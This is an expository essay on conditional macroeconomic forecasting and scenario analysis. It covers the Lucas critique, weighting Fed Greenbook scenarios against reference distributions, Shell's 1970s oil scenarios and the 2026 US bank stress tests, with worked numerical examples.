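Suppose unions have asked for only modest raises after oil shocks because the central bank always raised interest rates to bring inflation down. An economist who estimated a VAR on data from those years would find that oil shocks have little effect on wages. If she used it to predict what would happen if the bank stopped responding to oil shocks, she would underestimate inflation, because unions would notice the change and ask for larger raises. The ECB's severe scenario has the same problem because it assumes no additional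 policy response.

Leeper and Zha (2002), in *Empirical Analysis of Policy Interventions*, accept the critique but limit its scope. They argue that an economist can still use such a model if both the policy change and its effects are consistent with history. A central bank often sets rates slightly higher or lower than its past behaviour would suggest, and nobody concludes that it has adopted a new policy. Leeper and Zha call these interventions modest. They compare the policy shocks a projection needs with the usual size of such shocks, and treat the projection as unreliable if the shocks are too unusual.

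A run of small shocks can also be immodest. One quarterly surprise of one standard deviation is unremarkable, but eight in a row in the same direction add up to 8. The sum of eight independent shocks has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √8, or 2.83, so this run is 2.8 standard deviations from the mean. People would probably start to expect low rates long before the eighth cut, which the model still treats as a surprise. This is a problem for the scenario in which the Fed holds its rate at 1% for two years, if the shocks needed to keep it there are mostly in the same direction.

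Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer tested how much the Fed could do about the severe oil scenario by adding a surprise rate rise in the first quarter. For each rise, the table combines the size of the shock needed with how often shocks at least that large have occurred.

| Extra rate rise | Required shock, standard deviations | Share of quarters, 1969–2025 | Share of quarters since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
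| 0.25 points | 1.6 | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| 0.50 points | 3.1 | 1.0% | none |
| 0.75 points | 4.7 | 0.3% | none |

A rate rise of 0.25 points lowers inflation by at most 0.12 points and reduces annual growth by about half a point at first. Because the model is linear, a rise of 0.75 points has three times the effect. It would take less than half a point off an inflation peak of 5% and push growth slightly below zero at the start. The model is most trustworthy for small rate rises and becomes less so as they get large enough to affect inflation much.

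The critique applies to the oil path as well. An oil price shock of six standard deviations is far from modest, and firms might respond by revising prices more often, as many seem to have done in 2022. The model also treats every further rise in the oil price as a new surprise, although traders and companies would expect a blockade to last for some time and act accordingly. If they raised prices early, inflation would come sooner than projected.

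### Does knowing the true path improve a forecast?

Economists can test the statistical part of the method by forecasting from a past date and conditioning on the path that followed. Waggoner and Zha did this for a difficult period. They estimated a model of six US variables on monthly data up to December 1980, then forecast the next four years given the interest rates the Fed actually set. When they treated the estimated equations as exact, they predicted a much worse recession in 1982 than the actual 2.1% fall in output, and missed inflation and unemployment by a wide margin in every year.

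Allowing for uncertainty about the equations improved the forecasts considerably. It widened the ranges and moved their centres, and most outcomes then fell inside or close to ranges meant to have a 68% chance of containing them. But Waggoner and Zha didn't compare these forecasts with unconditional ones, so their test doesn't show how much conditioning on the interest rate path helped.

Clark and McCracken made that comparison using a model of seven US variables. They produced forecasts from 1991 to 2007, updating the model's estimates every quarter. They made each forecast twice, once without any condition and once given the actual interest rate path for the next eight quarters. The table shows the typical errors (root mean squared errors) in percentage points.

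| Quarters ahead | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, unconditional | 2.12 | 2.30 | 2.35 | 2.13 |
| Growth, given the true rate path | 2.09 | 2.24 | 2.01 | 2.28 |
| Inflation, unconditional | 0.86 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.41 |
| Inflation, given the true rate path | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 1.35 |

Knowing the path reduced the errors for inflation at every horizon, and for growth up to a year ahead. Two years ahead, it made the growth forecasts worse. Most of the improvements were also smaller than the model's own estimates. For inflation two years ahead, the estimated reduction in mean squared error was 1.05, but the actual reduction was 0.17.

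This is disappointing. The condition was true, and it should have been informative because the Fed sets rates partly in response to the economy. Oil prices might be a more useful condition for inflation, since the ECB traced most of its errors in 2022 to energy prices.

True information can make a forecast worse if the forecaster misjudges how it relates to the outcome. In the inflation example, suppose she uses a correlation of r but the true correlation is ρ. With both variables measured in standard deviations, the mean squared error of her conditional forecast is

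1 − 2rρ + r²

compared with 1 for the unconditional forecast. If r and ρ are both 0.5, the error falls to 0.75. If the true correlation is zero, it rises to 1.25. With a positive r, conditioning helps only when ρ is greater than r/2, so she can overestimate the correlation by up to a factor of two before she would do better to ignore the oil price.

This kind of mistake wouldn't show up in a forecaster's record of unconditional forecasts. Clark and McCracken simulated an economy in which only the correlation between surprises changed. A test that compared the accuracy of conditional and unconditional forecasts detected the change in 40% to 95% of samples, depending on the amount of data and the horizon. Standard tests of the unconditional forecasts flagged a change in only 7% to 15%, about as often as they would by chance. An institution that publishes scenarios therefore needs to check its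 conditional forecasts separately, as ECB staff did with their inflation errors.

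## The Federal Reserve's scenarios of 2007 and 2018, and how to give them probabilities

A conditional projection can be accurate without showing how likely its condition is. Staff at the Federal Reserve Board have faced this problem since the mid-1990s, when they began adding alternative scenarios to their confidential briefing for the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. They called the briefing the Greenbook until 2009 and have called it the Tealbook since. The Fed releases each edition after five years, so economists can compare old scenarios with what followed.

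The baseline forecast in the Tealbook is the staff's judgment, not the output of one model. In December 2018 the staff forecast growth of 2.4% for 2019, while FRB/US, their main model of the American economy, gave 1.1%. They also present several scenarios, each with a cause and a path for growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates. Since 2017 the chapter containing these scenarios has also included a predictive distribution for growth. Adrian and colleagues point out that the scenarios and the distribution are not formally linked. A policymaker can learn from a scenario how a financial crisis might unfold, but not how likely it is, and can see from the distribution that a recession has become more likely, but not why.

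Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York wrote a briefing for their bank's president called the Blackbook. In it, they gave each scenario a weight based on their judgment and combined the scenarios into a full distribution. This was in effect a scenario tree with one layer, whose branches they added up.

### Three assessments of 2008

The Board's staff wrote seven domestic scenarios for the Greenbook of December 2007.

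| Scenario | What it assumes | Growth over 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 1.3% |
| Greater housing correction | The housing market gets worse than in the baseline | 0.9% |
| Credit crunch | Lenders sharply restrict credit to firms and households | −0.4% |
| Stronger domestic demand | Financial stress holds spending back less | 1.7% |
| Stronger demand, better exports | Exports also grow faster | 1.9% |
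| More room to grow | The economy's capacity expands faster | 1.9% |
| Greater cost pressures | Firms pass on more of their costs | 1.2% |
| Market-based interest rate | The Fed follows the rate path in futures markets | 1.6% |

The staff gave growth in the baseline a 70% range of 0.1% to 2.5%, and only the credit crunch scenario falls outside it. The other six scenarios describe different causes, but all lead to growth that the staff already considered unremarkable.

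New York Fed staff put the probability of negative growth in 2008 at roughly 15%. Respondents to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Philadelphia Fed runs, put it at about 3%. The New York figure is approximate because the Blackbook shows it in a bar chart without numbers, and Adrian and colleagues had the AI system Claude estimate the heights of the bars.

These probabilities compare average output in 2008 with average output in 2007, while the Board's scenarios compare the last quarter of each year. The difference matters when an economy starts to shrink or recover. Suppose output is 98, 99, 100 and 101 in the four quarters of one year and 101, 100.5, 100 and 99.5 in the next. Average output rises by about 0.75%, but output at the end of the second year is 1.5% lower than at the end of the first. After Adrian and colleagues converted both distributions to the Board's measure,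 the New York Fed's probability of negative growth was 25% and the survey's was 7%.

The New York Fed had information that most forecasters lacked. Its traders dealt with large financial firms every day, and its supervisors could examine the biggest banks' balance sheets. In August 2007 its president, Timothy Geithner, warned the committee that if it waited for clear evidence of weaker demand, it would "inevitably be too late".

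The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American recessions, later put the start of the recession in December 2007. Output fell over the following year, and the downturn was worse than either of the Board's two downside scenarios. The fall was about 3.6 times (25/7) as probable under the New York Fed's distribution as under the survey's. This is useful evidence for the New York staff's judgment, but it comes from a single famous episode, in which a forecaster who predicted a crash every year would have done even better.

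### Growth-at-risk

New York Fed economists later developed a statistical method, *growth-at-risk*, that uses the same kind of warning signs. Instead of predicting only average growth from financial conditions, they predict each percentile of growth separately. In a simplified form,

Q_τ(growth) = a_τ + b_τF

where Q_τ is the τth percentile of growth over the next year and F is a measure of financial stress, based on indicators such as credit spreads and share price volatility.

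Suppose that in normal times, when F is 0, the 5th percentile of growth is −0.5%, the median is 2.5% and the 95th percentile is 4.5%. If one unit of stress lowers these by 2, 0.5 and 0.1 points, then two units lower them to −4.5%, 1.5% and 4.3%. The 5th percentile falls by four points, while the median falls by one and the 95th percentile hardly changes. Growth-at-risk studies find this pattern in real data. The economists then fit a smooth curve to the percentiles to get a full distribution.

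The Board added a distribution of this type to the Tealbook in 2017, and the New York Fed has published its own, Outlook-at-Risk, since 2023. The International Monetary Fund applied the method to 21 economies in 2017. Later work found that easy financial conditions reduce the risk of a slump in the near term but increase it further ahead, so a one-year distribution can look reassuring even as the longer-term risk grows. In April 2019, Fed staff added a two-year version because the one-year exhibit could show balanced risks when they saw larger dangers later on. They suspended the two-year version during the pandemic because they considered it unreliable.

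### Matching scenarios to a distribution

Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk*, proposed a way to weight scenarios using a distribution of this kind. Scenario Synthesis has four steps:

1. Write the baseline and each scenario as a predictive distribution, p₀(y), p₁(y) and so on. If a scenario has only a point forecast, find the distribution that agrees with that forecast and otherwise differs as little as possible from the baseline, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the baseline is a normal distribution and the forecast is a mean, this simply shifts the baseline curve to the new mean and keeps its width.
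2. Choose a *reference distribution* p(y) to represent the unconditional forecast. It might come from a survey, from growth-at-risk or from staff judgment.
3. Mix the scenarios, using weights that are at least zero and add up to one: f(y) = α₀p₀(y) + α₁p₁(y) + …
4. Choose the weights that make the mixture f as hard as possible to distinguish from the reference p.

The last step needs a measure of how hard two distributions are to tell apart. Imagine that someone tosses a fair coin to choose between f and p, draws one growth figure from the chosen distribution and shows it to an observer. The observer knows both distributions but not the result of the toss. On seeing the figure y, she should give f a probability of f(y)/(f(y) + p(y)). The *expected misclassification rate* is the average probability she gives to the wrong distribution:

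EMR = ∫ f(y)p(y) / (f(y) + p(y)) dy

If the two distributions are identical, she learns nothing from the figure and the rate is 0.5, its maximum. If they don't overlap, she always knows the answer and the rate is zero.

In the 2026 paper, Adrian and colleagues add a rule that no scenario may have more weight than the baseline, because the baseline is the central projection. A small penalty also keeps every weight above zero.

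Take a baseline and one scenario, a credit squeeze, with three possible outcomes.

| | Deep recession | Shallow recession | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Credit squeeze | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Reference | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Mixture, one third credit squeeze | 3.3% | 26.7% | 70% |

With separate outcomes the integral becomes a sum. For the baseline alone it is

0 + (0.1 × 0.2)/0.3 + (0.9 × 0.7)/1.6 = 0.460

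Giving the squeeze a weight of one third raises the rate to 0.025 + 0.114 + 0.350 = 0.489, while a weight of one half lowers it to 0.484. Without the penalty, the best weight is about a third.

The mixture gives a deep recession a probability of 3.3%, when the reference gives it 10%, even though the rate of 0.489 looks nearly perfect. The criterion averages over all outcomes, so a large relative error about a rare one has little effect on it. Part of the one-in-three weight on a credit squeeze accounts for a deeper crisis that no scenario describes, so that weight is not the probability of a credit squeeze.

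### The 2007 scenarios

Adrian and colleagues treated the Greenbook similarly, matching its scenarios first to the New York Fed's distribution and then to the survey's. They left out the scenario with better exports because it has the same growth forecast as "more room to grow", so the method can't be used to distinguish the two.

| December 2007 | Weight, New York Fed as reference | Weight, survey as reference |
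|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.8% | 31.3% |
| Greater housing correction | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Credit crunch | 23.8% | 1.3% |
| Stronger domestic demand | 23.8% | 31.3% |
| More room to grow | 23.8% | 31.3% |
| Greater cost pressures | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Market-based interest rate | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Misclassification rate of the mixture | 0.430 | 0.452 |

With the New York Fed's distribution as the reference, the credit crunch has a weight of almost one quarter, and the mixture is only moderately better than the baseline alone, which scores 0.396. The published parameters show that the mixture differs from the reference mainly in the probability of a severe recession. It gives negative growth a probability of about 21%, not far below the reference's 25%, but it gives a fall of more than 2% a probability of only about 2%, compared with 11% in the reference.

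Adrian and colleagues blame the mildness of the downside scenarios and the model behind them. The staff produced all seven with FRB/US, which doesn't include the bank runs, forced asset sales and falling collateral values that can turn a credit shock into a crisis. The Greenbook also contained separate international simulations, one of which involved a risk to US growth, so the domestic scenarios alone understate what the staff had considered.

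Some of the gap also comes from how Adrian and colleagues filled in the missing distributions. The Greenbook gives only point forecasts for its scenarios, so Adrian and colleagues gave every scenario the same symmetric spread as the baseline. An economist who expected a credit crunch would surely be less certain about growth than one who expected an ordinary year. Doubling the spread of the credit-crunch scenario alone, with the weights unchanged, would raise the probability of a fall of more than 2% from about 2% to about 6%.

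With the survey as the reference, the weight of the credit crunch drops to about 1% and the optimistic scenarios gain weight. The baseline's own distribution has about 12% of its probability below zero growth, compared with 7% for the survey, so matching the survey requires scenarios with higher growth than the baseline. The gap is now at the high-growth end, because the scenarios aren't optimistic enough. The survey is easier to match overall, but only because its respondents gave so little probability to bad outcomes.

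The rule protecting the baseline also affects these numbers. The largest scenario weights all exactly equal the baseline's, which suggests that the rule kept them from going higher. For the survey, the rule worsens the match. "More room to grow" scores 0.469 on its own, compared with 0.452 for the best mixture the rule allows. The 23.8% for the credit crunch therefore partly reflects an institutional convention.

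### The 2018 scenarios

December 2018 was calmer, and staff had by then started using several models. They built the recession scenario with a model that has a more detailed financial sector, and the foreign slowdown with one that covers several countries. Adrian and colleagues matched the scenarios to the Board's growth-risk distribution and to Outlook-at-Risk, using estimates for 2018 from the series the New York Fed first published in 2023. They also produced a version that matches growth and inflation together.

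| December 2018 | Growth in 2019 | Core inflation in 2019 | Weight, Outlook-at-Risk | Weight, Board's distribution | Weight, Outlook-at-Risk with inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.4% | 2.0% | 47.6% | 87.1% | 37.6% |
| Financial-based recession | −0.7% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 0.3% | 6.0% |
| Stronger supply side | 3.1% | 2.0% | 15.3% | 8.6% | 15.2% |
| Supply constraints | 2.4% | 2.6% | left out | left out | 0.6% |
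| Greater interest rate sensitivity | 1.5% | 2.0% | 13.3% | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Foreign slowdown | 1.6% | 1.7% | 16.9% | 2.2% | 37.6% |
| Misclassification rate of the mixture | | | 0.492 | 0.491 | 0.477 |

For growth alone, the scenarios nearly cover the risks in both distributions. With Outlook-at-Risk as the reference, Adrian and colleagues describe the outlook as slightly tilted to the downside: almost half of the weight is on the baseline, 15% on better growth, about 30% on a mild slowdown and 7% on a recession that begins in the financial system. These weights make the five scenarios much more useful to a committee.

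The Board's distribution gives a less interesting result because it is so similar to the baseline. The Tealbook percentiles that Adrian and colleagues reproduce imply a 5% chance of growth of 0.7% or less, which is at least 1.7 points below the baseline. The recession scenario, at −0.7%, is far below that, so it gets almost no weight. The mixture also matches the distribution slightly less well than the baseline alone does (0.491 against 0.493), probably because the penalty spreads some weight over scenarios that don't improve the match.

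Adrian and colleagues were more critical of the 2018 scenarios in their earlier paper, where they wrote that the Tealbook lacked a very negative scenario in both 2007 and 2018.

Adding inflation makes the match harder and changes the weights considerably. Outlook-at-Risk's inflation forecast was lower and more uncertain than the baseline's. The foreign slowdown scenario combines weak growth with low inflation, so its weight rises from 17% to 38%. The greater interest rate sensitivity scenario has almost the same growth forecast but inflation at the baseline's 2.0%, and its weight falls from 13% to 3%.

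### Central banks try the method

In *Towards a method for guiding monetary policy in times of great uncertainty*, Stéphane Lhuissier (2026) of the Banque de France applied the method to the euro area projections of June 2025, when nobody knew what tariffs the United States would settle on. Three scenarios had been published: a baseline, a more moderate one and a severe one. Lhuissier used the ECB's Survey of Professional Forecasters as the reference.

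Lhuissier also included an artificial scenario called "Other". Adrian and colleagues had suggested such a backstop for cases where the scenarios leave something out. One method combines the median of the scenarios' central forecasts with the lowest 15th percentile and the highest 85th percentile in the set. This deliberately wide distribution improves the match but has no story attached. It resembles the "all other problems" branch of the fault tree, except that a formula sets its weight and nobody has to imagine what belongs there.

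For growth in 2026, the baseline and "Other" each had a weight of about 30%, the moderate scenario 27% and the severe one 12%. Lhuissier interprets the large weight on "Other" as a sign that the official scenarios didn't cover everything forecasters had in mind.

The next step was to find the best path for interest rates. In every scenario, it included a cut to 2% in June 2025. After that, the best path in the baseline and moderate scenarios had one more quarter-point cut by the end of the year than markets expected, and in the severe scenario it had two more. The weighted result was one more cut. The ECB didn't make that extra cut, because the economy proved more resilient than expected.

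The exact weights hardly mattered here, because two of the three scenarios led to nearly the same policy and the third had little weight. The survey was dated 25 July, so nobody could have used these weights at the June meeting. Adrian and colleagues also warn against treating the best policy as a weighted average of the best policies for each scenario, because policy changes outcomes and policymakers can update their beliefs as events unfold.

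A Bank of England team applied the method to the three scenarios of April 2026. Adrian and colleagues report that, three years ahead, the mixture captured about 87% of the inflation risk in the Decision Maker Panel, a survey of British businesses. It did less well on interest rates. A year ahead, the scenarios spanned roughly the 25th to the 75th percentile of market expectations, leaving out about half of the probability.

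*Looking beyond the baseline* (Zimic, 2026), published on the ECB's blog in November 2026, discusses using scenario synthesis to assess risks. A central bank that withholds probabilities, as the ECB did in June, could use a synthesis to publish weights. It would not have to defend them as its own estimate of how a war will go, because the weights depend on a stated reference that others can replace.

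Adrian and colleagues also think scenarios could be useful within committees. Members may disagree about which shocks are coming, how the economy responds to them, or whether inflation or unemployment does more harm. A single point forecast from each member mixes all three. If each member instead worked with staff on a scenario that reflected their own assumptions and preferred model, the committee could see why its members disagreed. A poor match between their scenarios and the reference would show that no member had covered some risk.

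### When a weight is a probability

The weights can be read as probabilities only if a single model is used throughout and the scenarios are mutually exclusive and exhaustive. Neither Fed example meets these conditions. In 2007 one model produced all the scenarios, but the references came from people's judgment, and a housing slump and a credit crunch could easily happen together. In 2018 the scenarios came from several models. Lhuissier likewise says that the weights measure how plausible forecasters find a scenario, not the probability that it will occur.

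The housing scenario shows how misleading the other reading could be. In December 2007, during a financial crisis closely tied to mortgages, it had a weight of less than 1% with either reference. Adrian and colleagues explain that this doesn't make housing risks unimportant. A scenario's weight depends on the shape it adds to the mixture, whatever its cause. The housing scenario's growth forecast was only 0.4 points below the baseline, so it didn't help match the lower end of the distribution.

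The change in the foreign slowdown's weight in 2018 supports the same conclusion, because the probability of a slowdown abroad can't depend on whether an economist looks at growth alone or at growth and inflation. Matching more variables should help to separate scenarios that have the same effect on growth, but it requires assumptions about how those variables move together. Most reference distributions cover only one variable at a time, and only about a year ahead.

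Errors in the reference also carry over into the weights. A committee that relied on the survey in December 2007, the month the recession began, would have given the credit crunch a weight of about 1%. Adrian and colleagues recommend calculating the weights for each credible reference and reporting the range. For the credit crunch, that range is 1% to 24%. Reporting it shows the uncertainty, but the committee still faces the difficult question of which reference to believe.

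The method is therefore better at finding gaps in a set of scenarios than at assigning probabilities to them. Even there, a good match isn't proof of good coverage, since anyone can keep adding scenarios until the curves agree. A forecaster who wants a probability for a credit crunch still has to estimate it directly, as the New York staff did, and can then use the reference as a check. With only the Board's baseline and its credit crunch, the chance of negative growth is about 12% in the first and 64% in the second. Someone who accepts the New York Fed's 25% overall must give the crunch a probability of about one quarter:

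0.12 + 0.52p = 0.25

Someone who accepts the survey's 7% would need a negative probability, and so has to reject the baseline or add a more optimistic branch.

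## Acting on scenarios: Shell's oil planning and the US bank stress tests

A committee that has scenarios still has to decide what to do. In the early 1970s, planners at Royal Dutch/Shell wrote several scenarios to change how the company's managers thought, then left the managers to act on them. The Federal Reserve writes one severe scenario a year, tests the largest American banks against it, and uses a formula to turn the results into a legal capital requirement for each bank. Neither approach relies on a numerical probability for any scenario.

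### How Shell's planners built their oil scenarios

Pierre Wack's *Scenarios* (1985) is the best-known account of scenario planning at Shell, where he ran the division responsible for it from 1971 to 1981. Since 1965 Shell had used a planning system that looked six years ahead and in effect assumed that existing trends would continue. Long-range studies then suggested that oil would soon switch from a buyers' market to a sellers' market, so Shell began to experiment with scenarios.

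Shell's first attempts failed. Its French company built four scenarios from two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market. These scenarios led only to obvious strategies that conflicted with one another. In 1971, a set for the whole group covered a future without surprises, a tripling of the taxes that oil-producing countries charged, slow economic growth, and a shift to coal and nuclear power. The scenarios were internally consistent, but top managers couldn't act on them. These managers regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploration, so Wack didn't think they were afraid of uncertainty. They could use geology to judge where to drill, but the scenarios gave them no comparable basis for judging the oil market.

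Wack's solution was to separate true uncertainties from *predetermined elements*, events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to unfold. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, people can expect high water at the foot of the Himalayas within two days and in Benares after about a week.

The oil market had similar elements. American natural gas production had levelled off, nuclear plants weren't opening fast enough, and Japan's demand for oil was growing by about 20% a year, so oil imports were about to rise much faster than before. The planners then worked out what each producing country would want to do. Iran's reserves would start to shrink after about five years, which would give it a reason to sell less oil at a higher price. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend. Wack concluded that no country had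 both ample reserves and ample use for the money, so producers would hold oil back and prices would rise. The planners didn't know when this would happen, how far prices would go or how governments would react.

In September 1972 Shell's planners presented two families of scenarios to top management. In the first, oil ran short around 1975, when a price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation. These scenarios differed in whether markets, governments or nobody solved the problem. In the second family there was somehow enough oil, and the planners used it to show managers what they would have to believe to carry on as before.

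One version of that second family required three "miracles". Explorers had to find huge reserves in every region, producers had to pump oil when they had no use for the revenue, and no war or accident could require spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of yielding the required reserves. If discoveries in different provinces are independent, the chance that three provinces all succeed is 0.3³, or 2.7%, and the chance that five do is 0.24%.

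Shell asked its main refining and marketing companies to test their existing strategies against two of the shortage scenarios and one in which the world muddled through. Over the following months, at most a third of the company's critical decision centres acted on what they had learned.

The planners went further in 1973 and treated the price shock as certain. They added two "phantom" scenarios. One delayed the shock by 5 years, the typical time to bring a new oil facility into service, and the other by 15 years, the typical time to pay one off. The planners used the phantoms to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for a shock that came that late.

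### Choosing a plan with and without probabilities

An invented example shows how such a test can lead to a decision. An oil company in 1973 can build refineries and tankers now, build them in stages, or postpone them. The table gives each plan's profit in millions of dollars. A plan's *regret* is how much less profit it makes than the best plan for the same scenario.

| Plan | Shock soon | Shock in 5 years | Shock in 15 years | Worst result | Largest regret |
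|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | −40 | 40 | 100 | −40 | 60 |
| Build in stages | 0 | 35 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Postpone | 20 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 90 |

A company that wants its worst outcome to be as good as possible should postpone, because it then earns at least 10. One that wants to minimize its largest regret should build in stages.

To maximise expected profit, it needs probabilities. Let p be the probability of a shock soon, and suppose the other two scenarios share the rest equally. The expected profits are then

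Build now: 70 − 110p

Build in stages: 42.5 − 42.5p

Postpone: 12.5 + 7.5p

Building now is best if the chance of an early shock is below about 41%, building in stages is best between 41% and 60%, and postponing is best above 60%. Managers who put the chance at 5% and 35% should therefore choose the same plan, even though they disagree a lot about the oil market. A smaller disagreement changes the best plan if it crosses a threshold, as it does for managers at 38% and 44%, though the wrong choice costs little near a threshold.

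The thresholds depend on the stakes. If building now would lose $200 million in an early shock instead of $40 million, it would stop being the best plan once the probability of that shock reached 12%. A company with that much to lose has to take seriously a scenario it considers unlikely. Probabilities don't matter if one plan does best in every scenario, as the European Central Bank claimed of its rate rises in 2026.

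The worst-case and regret rules still depend on a judgement about likelihood, because somebody has to decide which scenarios go in the table. The worst-case rule then gives a disaster the same influence whether its chance is one in a million or one in two. Under the regret rule, adding an option that the rule rejects can change which of the other options it selects. Suppose someone proposes hoarding crude oil, which would earn 100 in an early shock but lose 60 or 100 in the other scenarios. The largest regret from hoarding is 200, so the rule rejects it. But hoarding's profit of 100 raises the largest regret from building in stages to 100, while the largest regret from postponing stays at 90, so the company switches from building in stages to postponing.

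Scenarios can also suggest better plans. Rohrbeck Heger's *Using Scenarios as a Strategic Tool* (2019) quotes Wack's view that this benefit matters more in the long run than protection against risk. In the example, a refinery that the company could cheaply convert to make other products might be worth more than a better estimate of p.

### Early signs

A company that can wait may learn which scenario is coming. Suppose p is 50%, which makes building in stages the best plan, with an expected profit of 21.25. The company knows of a sign, such as a large producer limiting its output, that has an 80% chance of appearing within a year if the shock is close and a 20% chance otherwise.

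If the sign appears, the probability of an early shock rises to 80% and the company should postpone, for an expected profit of $18.5 million. If it doesn't appear, the probability falls to 20% and the company should build now, for an expected profit of $48 million. The sign is as likely to appear as not, so the average expected profit is $33.25 million. Watching for the sign is therefore worth $12 million, and the company should wait if a year's delay would cost less than that.

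A weaker sign that moved the probability only to 45% or 55% would be worth nothing, because building in stages would still be the best plan. A planner looking for early signs should therefore first identify the probabilities at which the best plan changes, then look for events that would move the forecast past one of them.

Several signs appear in Wack's account, though he gives no formal list. By 1972 a boom was beginning, which counted against the scenario in which ten years of slow growth kept demand down. In February of that year the oil trade press quoted the Saudi oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, as saying that oil left in the ground would be more profitable than money in the bank. The planners also ruled out two developments that could have delayed the shock: the discovery of reserves on a Middle Eastern scale in a country that could use the revenue, and the seizure of producing countries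 by consuming ones.

### How much Shell gained

The shock came in October 1973, about two years earlier than the 1972 scenarios had assumed. According to Futures Garden's *Scenario Planning*, Shell reportedly rose from seventh to second place among the major oil companies over the following years, but scholars dispute whether scenario planning caused the rise.

Managers first saw the shortage scenarios in September 1972, 13 months before the oil shock. A new facility took about five years to bring into service, so their decisions in those months could hardly have changed the refineries and tankers Shell owned when prices rose. If the scenarios helped, they mostly did so afterwards, by making managers quicker to cancel projects and accept that demand would grow slowly. Wack similarly writes that managers across the group now understood what was happening.

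Shell had other advantages. Wack says that it was already more decentralised than its rivals, which helped it adjust to conditions that differed from country to country. Oil companies also lost different concessions to producer governments. With only one company and one shock to study, nobody can separate these causes. Wack, the main witness, was also the planner in charge, and he wrote 12 years after the shock, knowing the outcome.

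Shell's success is also better evidence for good forecasting than for scenario planning. Wack argued that no single projection could be right, but by 1973 his team was telling managers that a price shock was inevitable and that the alternatives were illusions. They reached this near-unconditional forecast by studying producers' incentives, and they were right. They had also written the optimistic scenarios to be unconvincing. This is an effective way to persuade people, but if the planners had been wrong, it would have made Shell more confident in the mistake.

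Supporters of the method put less weight on prediction. A 2013 Harvard Business Review article argued that Shell's scenario planning "has never really been about predicting the future". That view makes the method hard to test, because a company can always claim that it helped its managers understand the world better.

The evidence from other firms is mostly case histories. The magazine strategy+business reports that most companies that write scenarios find it difficult to base real decisions on them, and that Shell has had the same trouble. A convincing study would compare similar firms that did and did not use scenarios, and record their plans beforehand. Otherwise, a link between scenarios and profits might only mean that successful firms can afford planning departments.

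### From a recession scenario to a bank's capital

The Fed doesn't leave action on its scenarios to the managers. It tests whether banks with at least $100 billion in assets could survive a severe recession and keep lending. It tests most of the largest banks every year and the smaller ones every other year. *2026 Federal Reserve Stress Test Results* (Federal Reserve, 2026) covers 32 banks, up from 22 in 2025.

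Fed staff write a baseline scenario and a *severely adverse* scenario, which determines the capital requirement. The 2026 baseline was close to private forecasters' consensus. Retail Banker International notes that the Fed emphasises that the scenarios are not predictions. The 2026 test covers nine quarters, from the start of 2026 to March 2028.

| Severely adverse scenario | 2025 test | 2026 test |
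|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | up 5.9 points to 10% | up 5.5 points to 10% |
| Output, peak to trough | −7.8% | −4.6% |
| House prices | −33% | −30% |
| Commercial property prices | −30% | −39% |
| Ten-year government bond yield | down 3.3 points to 1.0% | down 1.8 points to 2.3% |
| Extra yield on medium-grade corporate bonds | up 3.9 points to 5.0 | up 4.7 points to 5.7 |
| Share prices | −50% | −58% |

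Unemployment peaks at 10% in both years, so it rises more when the economy starts in better shape. The Fed designs its scenarios to be harsher in good times, because banks would otherwise need the least capital in a boom, when they may be taking the most risk.

The Fed's models combine this path with detailed data from each bank. To illustrate, an imaginary bank has $12 billion of *common equity tier 1 capital*, which is mostly shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Its risk-weighted assets, which are its assets adjusted for risk, total $100 billion, so its capital ratio is 12%.

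1. The models turn the scenario into a loss rate for each type of loan. The average rates in 2026 were 17.1% for credit cards, 9.0% for business loans and 1.5% for ordinary mortgages.
2. The bank has $20 billion, $30 billion and $50 billion of these loans, so it loses 3.42 + 2.70 + 0.75 = $6.87 billion.
3. It earns $4 billion before losses. Ignoring tax, its capital falls by $2.87 billion, and its capital ratio falls to 9.1%.
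4. The Fed adds the fall of 2.9 points to a year of planned dividends, say 0.4 points, to get a *stress capital buffer* of 3.3%. The buffer can't be lower than 2.5%.
5. The bank's requirement is the buffer plus a minimum of 4.5%, as Particle.news' *Fed Sets Final Bank-by-Bank Capital Requirements Effective Oct. 1* explains, or 7.8% here. The most systemically important banks must add a surcharge.

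A bank that falls below its requirement faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses, so it has a strong reason to act on the scenario, whatever its managers think of it.

### The 2026 results

The 32 banks lost $708 billion in the scenario. Credit cards accounted for $203 billion and business loans for $158 billion. The banks' combined capital ratio fell from 12.8% to 11.2%, then recovered to 12.7%, and every bank stayed above the minimum.

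Capital fell even though the banks made a combined pre-tax profit of $1.2 billion over the nine quarters. Banks must set money aside for loan losses when they expect them, so the cost comes early, while revenue arrives throughout. The combined ratio reached its lowest point after four quarters. Goldman Sachs's ratio fell from 14.3% to 11.4% and ended at 16.5%. Measuring capital only at the end of the scenario would miss such a bank's weakest point.

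The fall of 1.6 points was smaller than the 1.8-point fall in the 2025 test. Loan losses were higher, but so was projected interest income, partly because interest rates fell less in the new scenario. The smaller fall is weak evidence that banks became safer during 2025, because the scenario and the group of banks tested also changed.

The median bank's ratio fell by 1.8 points. Under the usual formula, a bank with that decline would have the minimum buffer of 2.5% unless its planned dividends added more than 0.7 points. But the 2026 results didn't change any bank's requirement, because the Fed had voted in February to keep the existing buffers until 2027 while it reconsidered its models.

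### One recession, and models that banks couldn't see

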